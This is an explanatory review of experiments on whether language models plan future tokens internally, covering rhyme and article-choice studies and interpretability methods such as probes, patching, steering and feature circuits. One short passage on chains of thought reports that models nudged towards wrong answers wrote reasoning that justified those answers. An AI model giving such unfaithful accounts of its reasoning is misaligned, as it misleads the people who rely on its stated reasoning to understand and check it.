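# Can large language models plan ahead and reason internally? The experimental evidence

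## What the question means and how a language model computes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. People often look further ahead when they write or solve problems. They choose a goal, work out what has to come before it, and keep intermediate results in mind. It is hard to tell from their output how far language models do the same, because different internal processes can produce the same words.

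Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, added "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model could produce such a line. Under improvisation, the model picks each word as it comes and looks for a rhyme with "grab it" only when it reaches the last word. Under planning, it chooses "rabbit" in advance and then picks earlier words that lead up to it. Both completions rhyme, and a reader can't tell from the text which procedure produced which.

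Questions with a hidden middle step raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". The model may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, using Texas as the unstated middle term, which researchers call the bridge entity. Or it may have learned a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" from its training text, and not used Texas at all. If the model instead writes "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", readers can see the middle step. Researchers call this kind of written intermediate reasoning a chain of thought.

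### From one token to the next

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token of its input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Gemma-2-2B has 26). The vector at a token position after a given layer is that position's hidden state at that layer.

Each layer does two things. Its attention part lets a position take in information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. Position $i$ computes a query vector $q_i$, every position $j$ up to $i$ offers a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the match between query and key sets how much of each value flows in:

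$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Several of these operations, known as attention heads, run side by side in each layer. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so that a hidden state is a running sum of everything earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call that running sum the residual stream.

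After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the hidden state at the final position with that token's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Training also uses next-token prediction. The model predicts the next token of an existing text. The training algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual token and propagates the error back through the network to adjust the parameters. This objective measures only how well the model predicts the next token. But the error at a later token also propagates through attention to earlier positions, so the model can learn to store information at an early position for use at a later one.

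A transformer can work through a problem in three ways. It can do so within one forward pass, where, for example, early layers compute "Texas" and later layers use that to compute "Austin". It can also store results in hidden states for later positions to reuse. Whatever the model computed at the end of "grab it" stays available through attention while it writes every word of the second line. Finally, it can write a result as text and read it back as input.

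Writing, unlike the other two, lets lower layers use a result from higher ones. When layer 20 attends to an earlier position, it reads the hidden state that enters layer 20 there, so unwritten results can move to later positions and higher layers but not back down. If "Texas" emerges only near the top of the stack, lower layers can't use it at any position unless the model writes the word and processes it from the bottom layer up. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of unwritten computation, which is the number of steps that can follow one another before an output.

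In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, calling a plan implicit when it is part of the hidden activations and explicit when the model outputs it. They also address an objection by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who argued that a system that spends constant time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This is an argument against general problem-solving within a single pass, but it applies much less to a modest task such as preparing a rhyme. Maar and colleagues draw a comparison with people, who plan ahead when they talk even though their general planning capacities are limited.

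A chain of thought also does not show that the model did all its work in the written text. Maar and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The suggested answer must already have been influencing the hidden states while the model wrote the argument for it.

### How far ahead people plan

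Speakers also produce words one after another, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how much of a sentence is ready when the first word comes out. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* estimates that encoding one word and preparing its first syllable takes about 600 milliseconds, while Dutch speakers in conversation produce 4.23 syllables a second. Speakers therefore say two or three syllables in the time it takes to prepare one word, so some of the sentence has to be ready when they start.

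The usual method is to show people a picture, ask them to describe it, and record when they start speaking and where they look beforehand. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, used scenes such as a tailor cutting a dress. Some pictures included a second object of the same kind as the last one to be named, such as another dress, so speakers had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". People started speaking about two seconds after the picture appeared, and the second object delayed them by roughly 150 milliseconds, even though English grammar would have let them put off planning that part of the sentence until they were already talking. Their eye movements responded to it within the first 200 to 600 milliseconds. Konopka concludes that speakers begin with a broad but coarse message (who is doing what to whom) and postpone details like the sleeves. They plan the wording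 a phrase or less at a time. In the earlier studies that Konopka reviews, speakers under time pressure or mental load planned the message less far ahead of the wording.

The number of words speakers have ready before they start a sentence is less settled. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* reports an effect in the brain's electrical responses for the first noun of a sentence but not the second, which suggests that speakers retrieve little more than one noun in advance. But *Lexical Planning in People Who Stutter* cites many studies in which fluent adults planned more than one word before they began. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Individual Differences in Speech Planning* collects proposals for the unit of planning that range from a single word to a whole phrase, and leaves open the possibility that no fixed unit exists.

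Recordings from inside the brain show the last stage, the preparation of sounds, in more detail. *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* describes neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode the order and make-up of a planned word's sounds before the speaker says it. In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) studied two people with paralysis who attempted to speak nonsense words on a signal. The team could decode all three consonants of the coming word from activity in parts of the premotor cortex before the signal. When the utterance had several words, the activity mostly reflected the first. This is weak evidence about speakers in general, because there were only two participants and both had a disease that impairs speech. It is consistent with the behavioural evidence, which suggests that speakers plan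 the broad message well ahead and the exact form shortly before speaking.

Researchers can measure numerically how far people look ahead in board games. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by simple features and searches a tree of possible continuations. Planning depth is the length of the sequence of best moves for both sides in that tree. The model fitted individual players' choices best at a depth of 4 to 6 moves. It correctly predicted 40.8% of moves not used to fit it, and the squares it searched resembled those the players looked at (an average correlation of 0.535). Over five sessions, thirty participants gained about 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. According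 to the model, 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer lapses of attention.

The depth of 5 is a parameter of the fitted model, though, not a direct observation. It is higher than players' own accounts would suggest, and it drops when the model stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. Even at a depth of 5, only the first few moves form a concrete plan.

Beginners look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested over a thousand people on 121 board games, almost all new to them. A model that looked one step ahead accounted for 81% of the variance in people's estimates of how a game would turn out, against 65% for a model that searched about five moves deep. People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*,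 the planner that best matched participants' first attempts searched exactly as deep as the puzzle required, for depths from 1 to 8. Human planning therefore sets no single standard for language models. A language model that prepares only a word or two ahead is within the range of what people do, at least when they talk.

Looking ahead also requires working memory, which briefly holds a small amount of information while it is in use. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 mentally may hold 340 in memory while working out 68. *Linguistic experience and processing speed differentially affect lexical retrieval and structural assembly* reports that people with more working memory started speaking later and then took less time over the utterance, which the researchers interpret as more advance planning. The later start appeared only after they controlled for processing speed and language experience. Global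 workspace theory is one of several broader theories of how the mind shares intermediate results. A standard transformer has no separate component for holding or sharing them. If it stores "Texas" as an intermediate result while computing "Austin", it does so in its hidden states or in the text it generates.

### Command of language and the ability to reason

Fluent text tempts readers to assume that there is thought behind it. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) divide the ability to use language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, including agreement in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where the verb must match "dogs" rather than the nearer "bedroom", and oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where "a" precedes a plural. Functional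 competence is the use of language to get things done in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, and an understanding of the situation and other people.

Two kinds of evidence from the human brain support the division. Brain imaging shows a network of areas, typically in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. The same areas don't respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, work through computer programs, listen to music or think about someone else's state of mind. The second kind comes from people with global aphasia, a severe language impairment, usually after a stroke, that leaves them with only a handful of words. Some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations, which suggests that these abilities don't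 depend on the brain's language system.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models were close to human level in formal competence in English but still patchy in functional competence. They considered models up to GPT-4, and their judgment about functional competence is now out of date. The distinction is still useful because we can't judge how well a model reasons from its grammar, or the reverse.

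*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) questions how much the brain evidence proves. It argues that two abilities may use different mechanisms in an adult even if they didn't develop separately, and that language may shape and regulate thought in ways that tests on people with aphasia don't detect. This objection seems sound but limited. An adult who loses language to a stroke learned to count, argue and plan while they still had it. The evidence shows that mature reasoning can run without the language network, but not whether reasoning could have developed without language.

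Language models learn grammar and whatever reasoning they have from the same prediction task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two use separate machinery inside the network, since models might reason better if they did. Analogy with humans can't settle this. Some tasks also need both at once. Choosing between "a" and "an" is a matter of form, but in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" the right article depends on the noun that follows, and only knowledge of the world can supply that noun.

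### What should count as planning

That sentence comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which proposes a strict definition of planning that the model does not write out. Given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must hold a representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce $t$ at a later position $n+k$, with $k > 1$ (forward planning), and to produce a context that $t$ fits (backward planning). In the accountant example, a representation of "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" meets the second condition.

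Their example of what falls short is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, forward planning is present. But the only word in between is "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the Austin representation helped produce "is", the model represented the answer early but didn't use it to choose the words leading up to it.

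The strict version separates retrieving an answer before it is needed from also using that answer to choose the words that lead up to it. The second is closer to what planning means in a game or a proof, because a goal governs the steps towards it. This standard may seem demanding, since a person who has the dress in mind while saying "The tailor is cutting" would ordinarily count as having planned the sentence, but might fail the backward condition.

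Other groups define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count backward planning as successful when the words leading up to the goal word make it more likely. Nainani and colleagues look for an internal element that represents a future word, then suppress it at an earlier position. To count as planning, the suppression must change the next token, change at least one intermediate token, and remove the future word from the output. If suppression has an effect only immediately before the word appears, they classify it as improvisation. Their test would miss a plan that doesn't affect the next token but takes effect three words later. It also excludes goal words that already appear in the prompt, because the model might simply be attending to them there. A finding that a model "does not plan" therefore has to be interpreted in light of the test used.

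### Reading hidden states and changing them

To apply any of these definitions, researchers have to examine the hidden states. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to extract information from the hidden states, such as which word the model will produce five tokens later. If the probe beats chance on text it hasn't seen, the hidden states contain that information. The decoders that Krasa and colleagues trained on neural activity are the same kind of probe.

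Finding information about a later token in a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far in advance even though the model does no planning. In ordinary text, a story about a harbour makes "boat" a likely word later, so a probe that predicts "boat" may only be detecting the topic. Earlier work has also shown that probes can extract information that the network never uses. To show use, an experimenter has to intervene by changing a hidden state during a run and checking whether the output changes.

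One way is patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. An experimenter might run the capital question once with Dallas and once with Miami, then insert the state at "Miami" into the Dallas run. If the answer switches from Austin to Tallahassee, the rest of the computation relied on information in that state. Repeating the swap at each layer shows where that information affects the answer.

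Ablation removes something, usually by setting it to zero, and tests whether the behaviour depended on it. Steering adds something. Maar and colleagues average the hidden states over many lines that end in one rhyme, do the same for another rhyme, and take the difference:

$$s = m\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

They set $m$ to 1.5, add $s$ to the hidden state at a single token near the end of the first line, and let the model continue without further intervention. Any change in the second line must therefore come from that one edit.

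These methods need something to remove or add, and single neurons make poor candidates because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, directions in hidden states that each stand for one recognisable concept, such as "rabbit". A transcoder is an auxiliary network that finds them. It takes the input $h$ of one of the model's MLPs and learns to reproduce that MLP's output by way of a long list of numbers $z$, almost all of them zero on any given input:

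$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\hat{h}'$ approximates the MLP's output. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. Hanna and Ameisen build a graph, called a feature circuit, from the features active on a given input. It shows how strongly each feature affects later features and the output.

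Interventions also have weaknesses. The effects in a feature circuit are exact only if the model's attention patterns are treated as fixed, and the labels rest on human judgement. Changing a hidden state too much can also break the model. When suppressing a feature led to garbled output, Nainani and colleagues classified the case as "can't say" rather than as planning or improvisation. As a check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated their interventions on randomly chosen features. Zeroing random features occasionally did damage too, but amplifying them never improved the model's choice of words, so an improvement from amplifying a feature is stronger evidence than damage from zeroing one.

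## Preparing for words a few tokens ahead: hidden states and the choice of "a" or "an"

Some of the first evidence that language models look ahead came from attempts to predict later words from a single hidden state. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" must contain enough to produce "New", since that is the next token. To test whether it also contained "York" and "City", Pal and colleagues copied it into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked what the model predicted from there. The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out what the hidden state held about the tokens that followed.

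This method matched the model's own later tokens about 48% of the time, with the best results from the middle layers. A bigram model, which guesses each token only from the one before it, managed 20.1%. The hidden states therefore contained some information about later words, but the test made prediction easier in two ways. Pal and colleagues supplied the correct tokens in between, so the model already had "New" when it had to predict "York". They also used only passages where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident about its next token, and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. Much of what the method recovered may have been the rest of a fixed phrase or a long word.

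### Preparing for later or leaving a trace

A hidden state can contain information about later words even if the model never learned to prepare for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for this information. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

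Training could encourage pre-caching, because errors at later tokens propagate back to earlier positions. To isolate this effect, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the model's parameters, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the expected error at position $j$, the total training signal is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction, while those with $j>i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions, which rewards pre-caching. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with what they call myopic training, which leaves out the $j>i$ terms. The gap in performance measures how much pre-caching contributes.

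They first built an artificial task that a small model can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is $x_n$. When it is on, the answer is a sum of ten sines, one for each of the ten preceding numbers. A two-layer model has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can add them up if each earlier position has already computed its own sine.

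Ordinary training produced this solution. With $p$ at 0.01, the ordinary model's error (scaled by $p$) was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Wu and colleagues used probes to find $\sin(10x_n)$ in the hidden state at position $n$ after the first layer, even though the answer at that position doesn't depend on it. When $p$ is 0.01, there is also a 90% chance that no later position will need it.

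On natural text, by contrast, myopic training only slightly worsened the performance of small language models like GPT-2, released in 2019. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The drop in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. So ordinary training can teach a transformer to prepare for later tokens when a task demands it, but small models seem to gain little from doing so in everyday text. The experiments are weaker evidence about current models, which are far larger than any Wu and colleagues trained.

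### Predicting a whole response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead than a few tokens. They trained probes on the hidden states of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of its response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution
- the animal that a story would feature
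- the option the model would choose after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

They tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the base version of each, before chat training. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for length and 0.82 for reasoning steps. The correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66, respectively, when they trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. On the four remaining properties, the probes beat chance in both settings.

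Dong and colleagues count any such success as "response planning", which is a loose standard. A request for an essay calls for a longer response than a request for a date, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one, so a probe could predict the length or number of steps from what the hidden states contain about the request. The multiple-choice result is harder to explain this way, though the model may just be retrieving a likely answer as soon as it has read the question.

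Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probes predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B, near 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models, and below 0.5 for the other models. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and copied the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, into the run on the other. In every model they patched, the output switched to the animal from the prompt that supplied the hidden states in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

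This is good evidence that the information the probes found had little effect on the choice of animal. It doesn't show that the model left the choice until later. The patch replaced only the last position, so the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt while it wrote, and the choice may have depended on hidden states at those earlier positions. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal were usually generic. "A small, curious" could introduce a squirrel as easily as a fox. Even if the model had settled on a fox in advance, there is no sign that it chose the earlier words to suit a fox.

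### How quickly the information fades

On ordinary text, linear probes predict tokens poorly beyond the next few words. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, let three models continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and trained linear probes to predict the token at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. On rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line did far better at predicting a rhyme word that came, on average, eight tokens later. This suggests that models represent distant words mainly when something in the text, such as a rhyme scheme, constrains them. But the probes may have missed information about later tokens in ordinary text, since Pal and colleagues' linear models recovered much less than the trained prompt did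 from the same kind of hidden state.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured the distance without probes. They trained small models from scratch on single tasks. An auxiliary network then compressed all the hidden states that a model had computed while reading its input into one of a limited number of codes, $A$. Another did the same for the final hidden state behind each token the model went on to write, giving a code $B$. The team calculated the mutual information between the two:

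$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the codes are independent, and it rises the more one code reveals about the other.

One task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, where mostly local rules decide which token may follow. Mutual information was highest for the first generated token and had dropped to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In another task, the model received a list of a small graph's connections in random order and had to write out a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here mutual information stayed high for later steps. On paths of four nodes, the codes contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare to working backwards from the goal. They add that the node next to the goal may simply be less uncertain, given the list of connections.

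They used the same graphs to test whether a model that writes one correct route also represents another. Each graph contained two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. When routes had four nodes, the model's hidden states in the cases it solved carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. With six nodes, the ratio was 1.45, and the model's accuracy dropped from 92% to 60%. Training models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference to these results.

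These figures are consistent with the idea that a model looks as far ahead as its task requires. But mutual information, like a successful probe, measures association. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. Testing whether a later word shapes an earlier one requires an intervention.

### Choosing an article for a noun not yet written

Hanna and Ameisen's accountant sentence allows this kind of experiment because "an" is correct only before a vowel sound. They tested models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to show the model that it should continue with an article and a noun.

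Of Hanna and Ameisen's 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without any planning. They therefore report recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of the 105 "an" descriptions for which the model wrote "an". They built two more tasks on the same principle, one with English verbs and one with Spanish articles.

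| Task | Example | Items | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant" | 458 | Zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1" | 360 | Poor at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es **el** pulpo" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is the octopus) | 411 | For "la", rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

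In the is/are task, every model produced the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. The smaller models did so even when the supplied verb was wrong, giving sentences such as "there are 1 dog". These models could therefore work out the number once they reached it. They failed to choose the right verb because they either hadn't worked out the number one token earlier or didn't use it.

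Hanna and Ameisen traced feature circuits to see how the larger models chose correctly. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". These activate features that make "an" more likely and features that favour words beginning with "acc". The "accountant" features seem to represent the word whether or not the model is about to write it, and aren't specific to planning.

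Hanna and Ameisen intervened on every feature that was active at "is" and tied to the planned noun. A feature counted as tied to the noun if it made the noun more likely or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. When a model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero, which made the correct article less likely. When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied the features by five, which made the correct article much more likely. Multiplying random features never helped.

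Both effects appeared almost only where the right article was "an". This makes sense if "a" is the default, since a model would then need information about the noun only to choose "an". Multiplying the features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often wrote "a" where they needed "an". Those two models had far fewer active planning features on the items they got wrong than on those they got right. They seem to fail at least partly because they don't activate the noun early enough, since the link from noun to article works once the noun is active.

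#### Does the noun affect the article directly?

A simpler explanation for these results is that the "accountant" feature happens to point partly in the direction of the vector the model uses to score "an". Amplifying the feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, without an intermediate step to determine which article the noun needs. The model would only need a separate mechanism that favours articles in general at that point in the sentence.

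Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, so the change could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". They also amplified the planning features in the middle of unrelated children's stories. The models often went on to write the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct effect, and it shows that the noun's influence on the article depends on the context and isn't a general mechanism that applies to every planned noun.

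The link was less clearly indirect in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread". In a small test of ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The largest models then produced the new noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases, against about 20% for the smallest. The effects were about half as large when all other features were held fixed. Hanna and Ameisen explain the remaining effect by suggesting that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features directly make them more likely.

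Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit spread over two tokens, so choosing "an" is just the start of writing that unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer with the is/are task, because "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. In that task they found features for the number, mostly for 1, and intervening on them changed the verb. The verb task is weaker in another way, because choosing "is" requires only the information that the answer is singular, whereas choosing "an" requires information about the sound of the particular word. The two tasks support each other because each objection applies mainly to one of them.

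The Spanish interventions had little effect, apparently because few planning features were active. The ones Hanna and Ameisen found often corresponded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so can't by itself determine whether to use "el" or "la". They suggest that Qwen-3 is too weak in Spanish for a fair test.

Planning in this sense differs from pre-caching because it helps with the very next token. An "accountant" feature that is active at "is" helps the model predict the article that follows, so even myopic training would reward it. Wu and colleagues' finding that small models do little pre-caching therefore doesn't conflict with an early representation of "accountant".

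### Planning from one billion parameters?

Maar and colleagues also studied the choice of article, but they used steering, which needs no transcoders, so they could test 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions designed to elicit one of twenty common nouns, half beginning with a vowel, such as "eye", and half with a consonant, such as "heart". For each pair of nouns, they computed a steering vector from the two sets of questions, as they had for rhymes, and added it at a single token at or near the end of a new question.

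When models answered a question about an eye, steering them towards "heart" made that word more common in their answers, though much less common than in answers to questions about the heart. It also made "a" more common and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. From this, Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning begins at 1 billion parameters.

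The results from their steering vectors could have another explanation. A vector computed from questions about eyes and hearts contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of hidden states, which might include a tendency to write "an" that the model represents separately from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen choose features by their connection to the noun and then check how the effect of intervening on them reaches the article, so their results are less open to this problem.

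Maar and colleagues addressed the problem in a smaller experiment with verbs, using Gemma3 27B, one of the largest models they tested. One prompt asked "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and started the answer with "Now there". Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. But across the test questions, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases, so the evidence comes from a few prompts. The check may also not work for other models, because in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, Qwen-3 14B and 32B tended to write "1" after "is" even when that was the wrong answer.

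#### Why the thresholds differ

Hanna and Ameisen find that reliable planning begins at 14 billion parameters, while Maar and colleagues find planning at 1 billion. Most of this difference comes from what they measured. Hanna and Ameisen measured unaided performance, and 14 billion is the size at which a model writes "an" in more than 80% of the cases that need it. Maar and colleagues looked for a change in the right direction after an intervention. A small model that writes "an" far too rarely can still write it somewhat more often when an experimenter steers it towards "eye". Maar and colleagues also used the layer and token position that worked best for each model, so their results show what a well-placed intervention can achieve.

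Hanna and Ameisen also find signs of planning in smaller models when they intervene. Multiplying the planning features by five improves the choice of article in models that usually get it wrong, and even poorly performing models have some of these features. On this measure, the two studies roughly agree that smaller models contain a weak connection between the coming noun and the article, which reliably affects the output only in larger models. Maar and colleagues similarly describe their results as showing planning that is present but weaker in the smallest models.

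The threshold also varies by task when the measure stays the same. Qwen-3 models succeed with "is" at 8 billion parameters and with "an" at 14 billion, but none succeeds with "la". Base versions of Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters or more have higher recall of "an" than the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. On the verb task, however, only the instruction-tuned versions reach high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because the article task resembles ordinary training text, whereas the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

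This pattern suggests that models learn to plan for one kind of construction at a time. Maar and colleagues' work on attention heads also suggests this, since the heads that carry information about a coming rhyme contribute little when a model answers a question. Success with articles therefore gives little reason to expect planning over longer distances, especially since the article comes immediately before the noun it has to match.

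## Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A rhyming couplet gives a model reason to look further ahead than the choice between "a" and "an" does. The second line has to make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A model that looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word may have no rhyming word that fits what it has already written. Choosing the word in advance would avoid this problem, and several research groups have looked inside models to see whether they do so.

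### How Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "rabbit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the couplet about the carrot. The researchers work at Anthropic, which developed Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they could examine and change the model's hidden states. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to build a feature circuit, tracing backwards from the last word of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

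An important part of the circuit ran through the line break, the token that separates the two lines. Features active at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with that sound, which in turn activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Both were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they fed into the features that produced "rabbit" at the end. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the last word to favour "rabbit".

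A feature circuit describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this one by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended on "habit" much more often. Maar and colleagues quote one of the resulting lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues could also make the model end the line on "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", by adding a "green" feature they had found in another poem.

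They then applied one combined edit, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", to one token at a time. The edit changed the ending only when applied at the line break, which *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls the sharpest evidence for planning. The suppression could only have worked there, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features weren't active anywhere else. But adding "green" closer to the end of the line had no effect either, which suggests that the model looks up its planned word specifically at the line break.

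#### How the middle of the line changes

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the circuit behind the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break were part of this circuit and promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model choose a different transition that suits "habit", so the model was planning backward from the rhyme word.

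Both lines begin "His hunger was", so in this example the choice of ending affected only the words after that. Other interventions changed more of the line. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

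The rest of the line didn't always fit the new ending this well. A poem about a bot named Claude got the line "who tried to be helpful and green", which ends with the injected word even though it makes no sense there. In another sample, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

#### Limits of the method

The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that an experimenter has inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

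"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its feature circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples come from those successes, and the paper describes them as existence proofs and a biased sample. The circuits also simplify what the model does. Some intervention results agree with the circuit by construction, because the method holds features at their edited values up to a chosen layer. The paper therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as a line that ends on "green".

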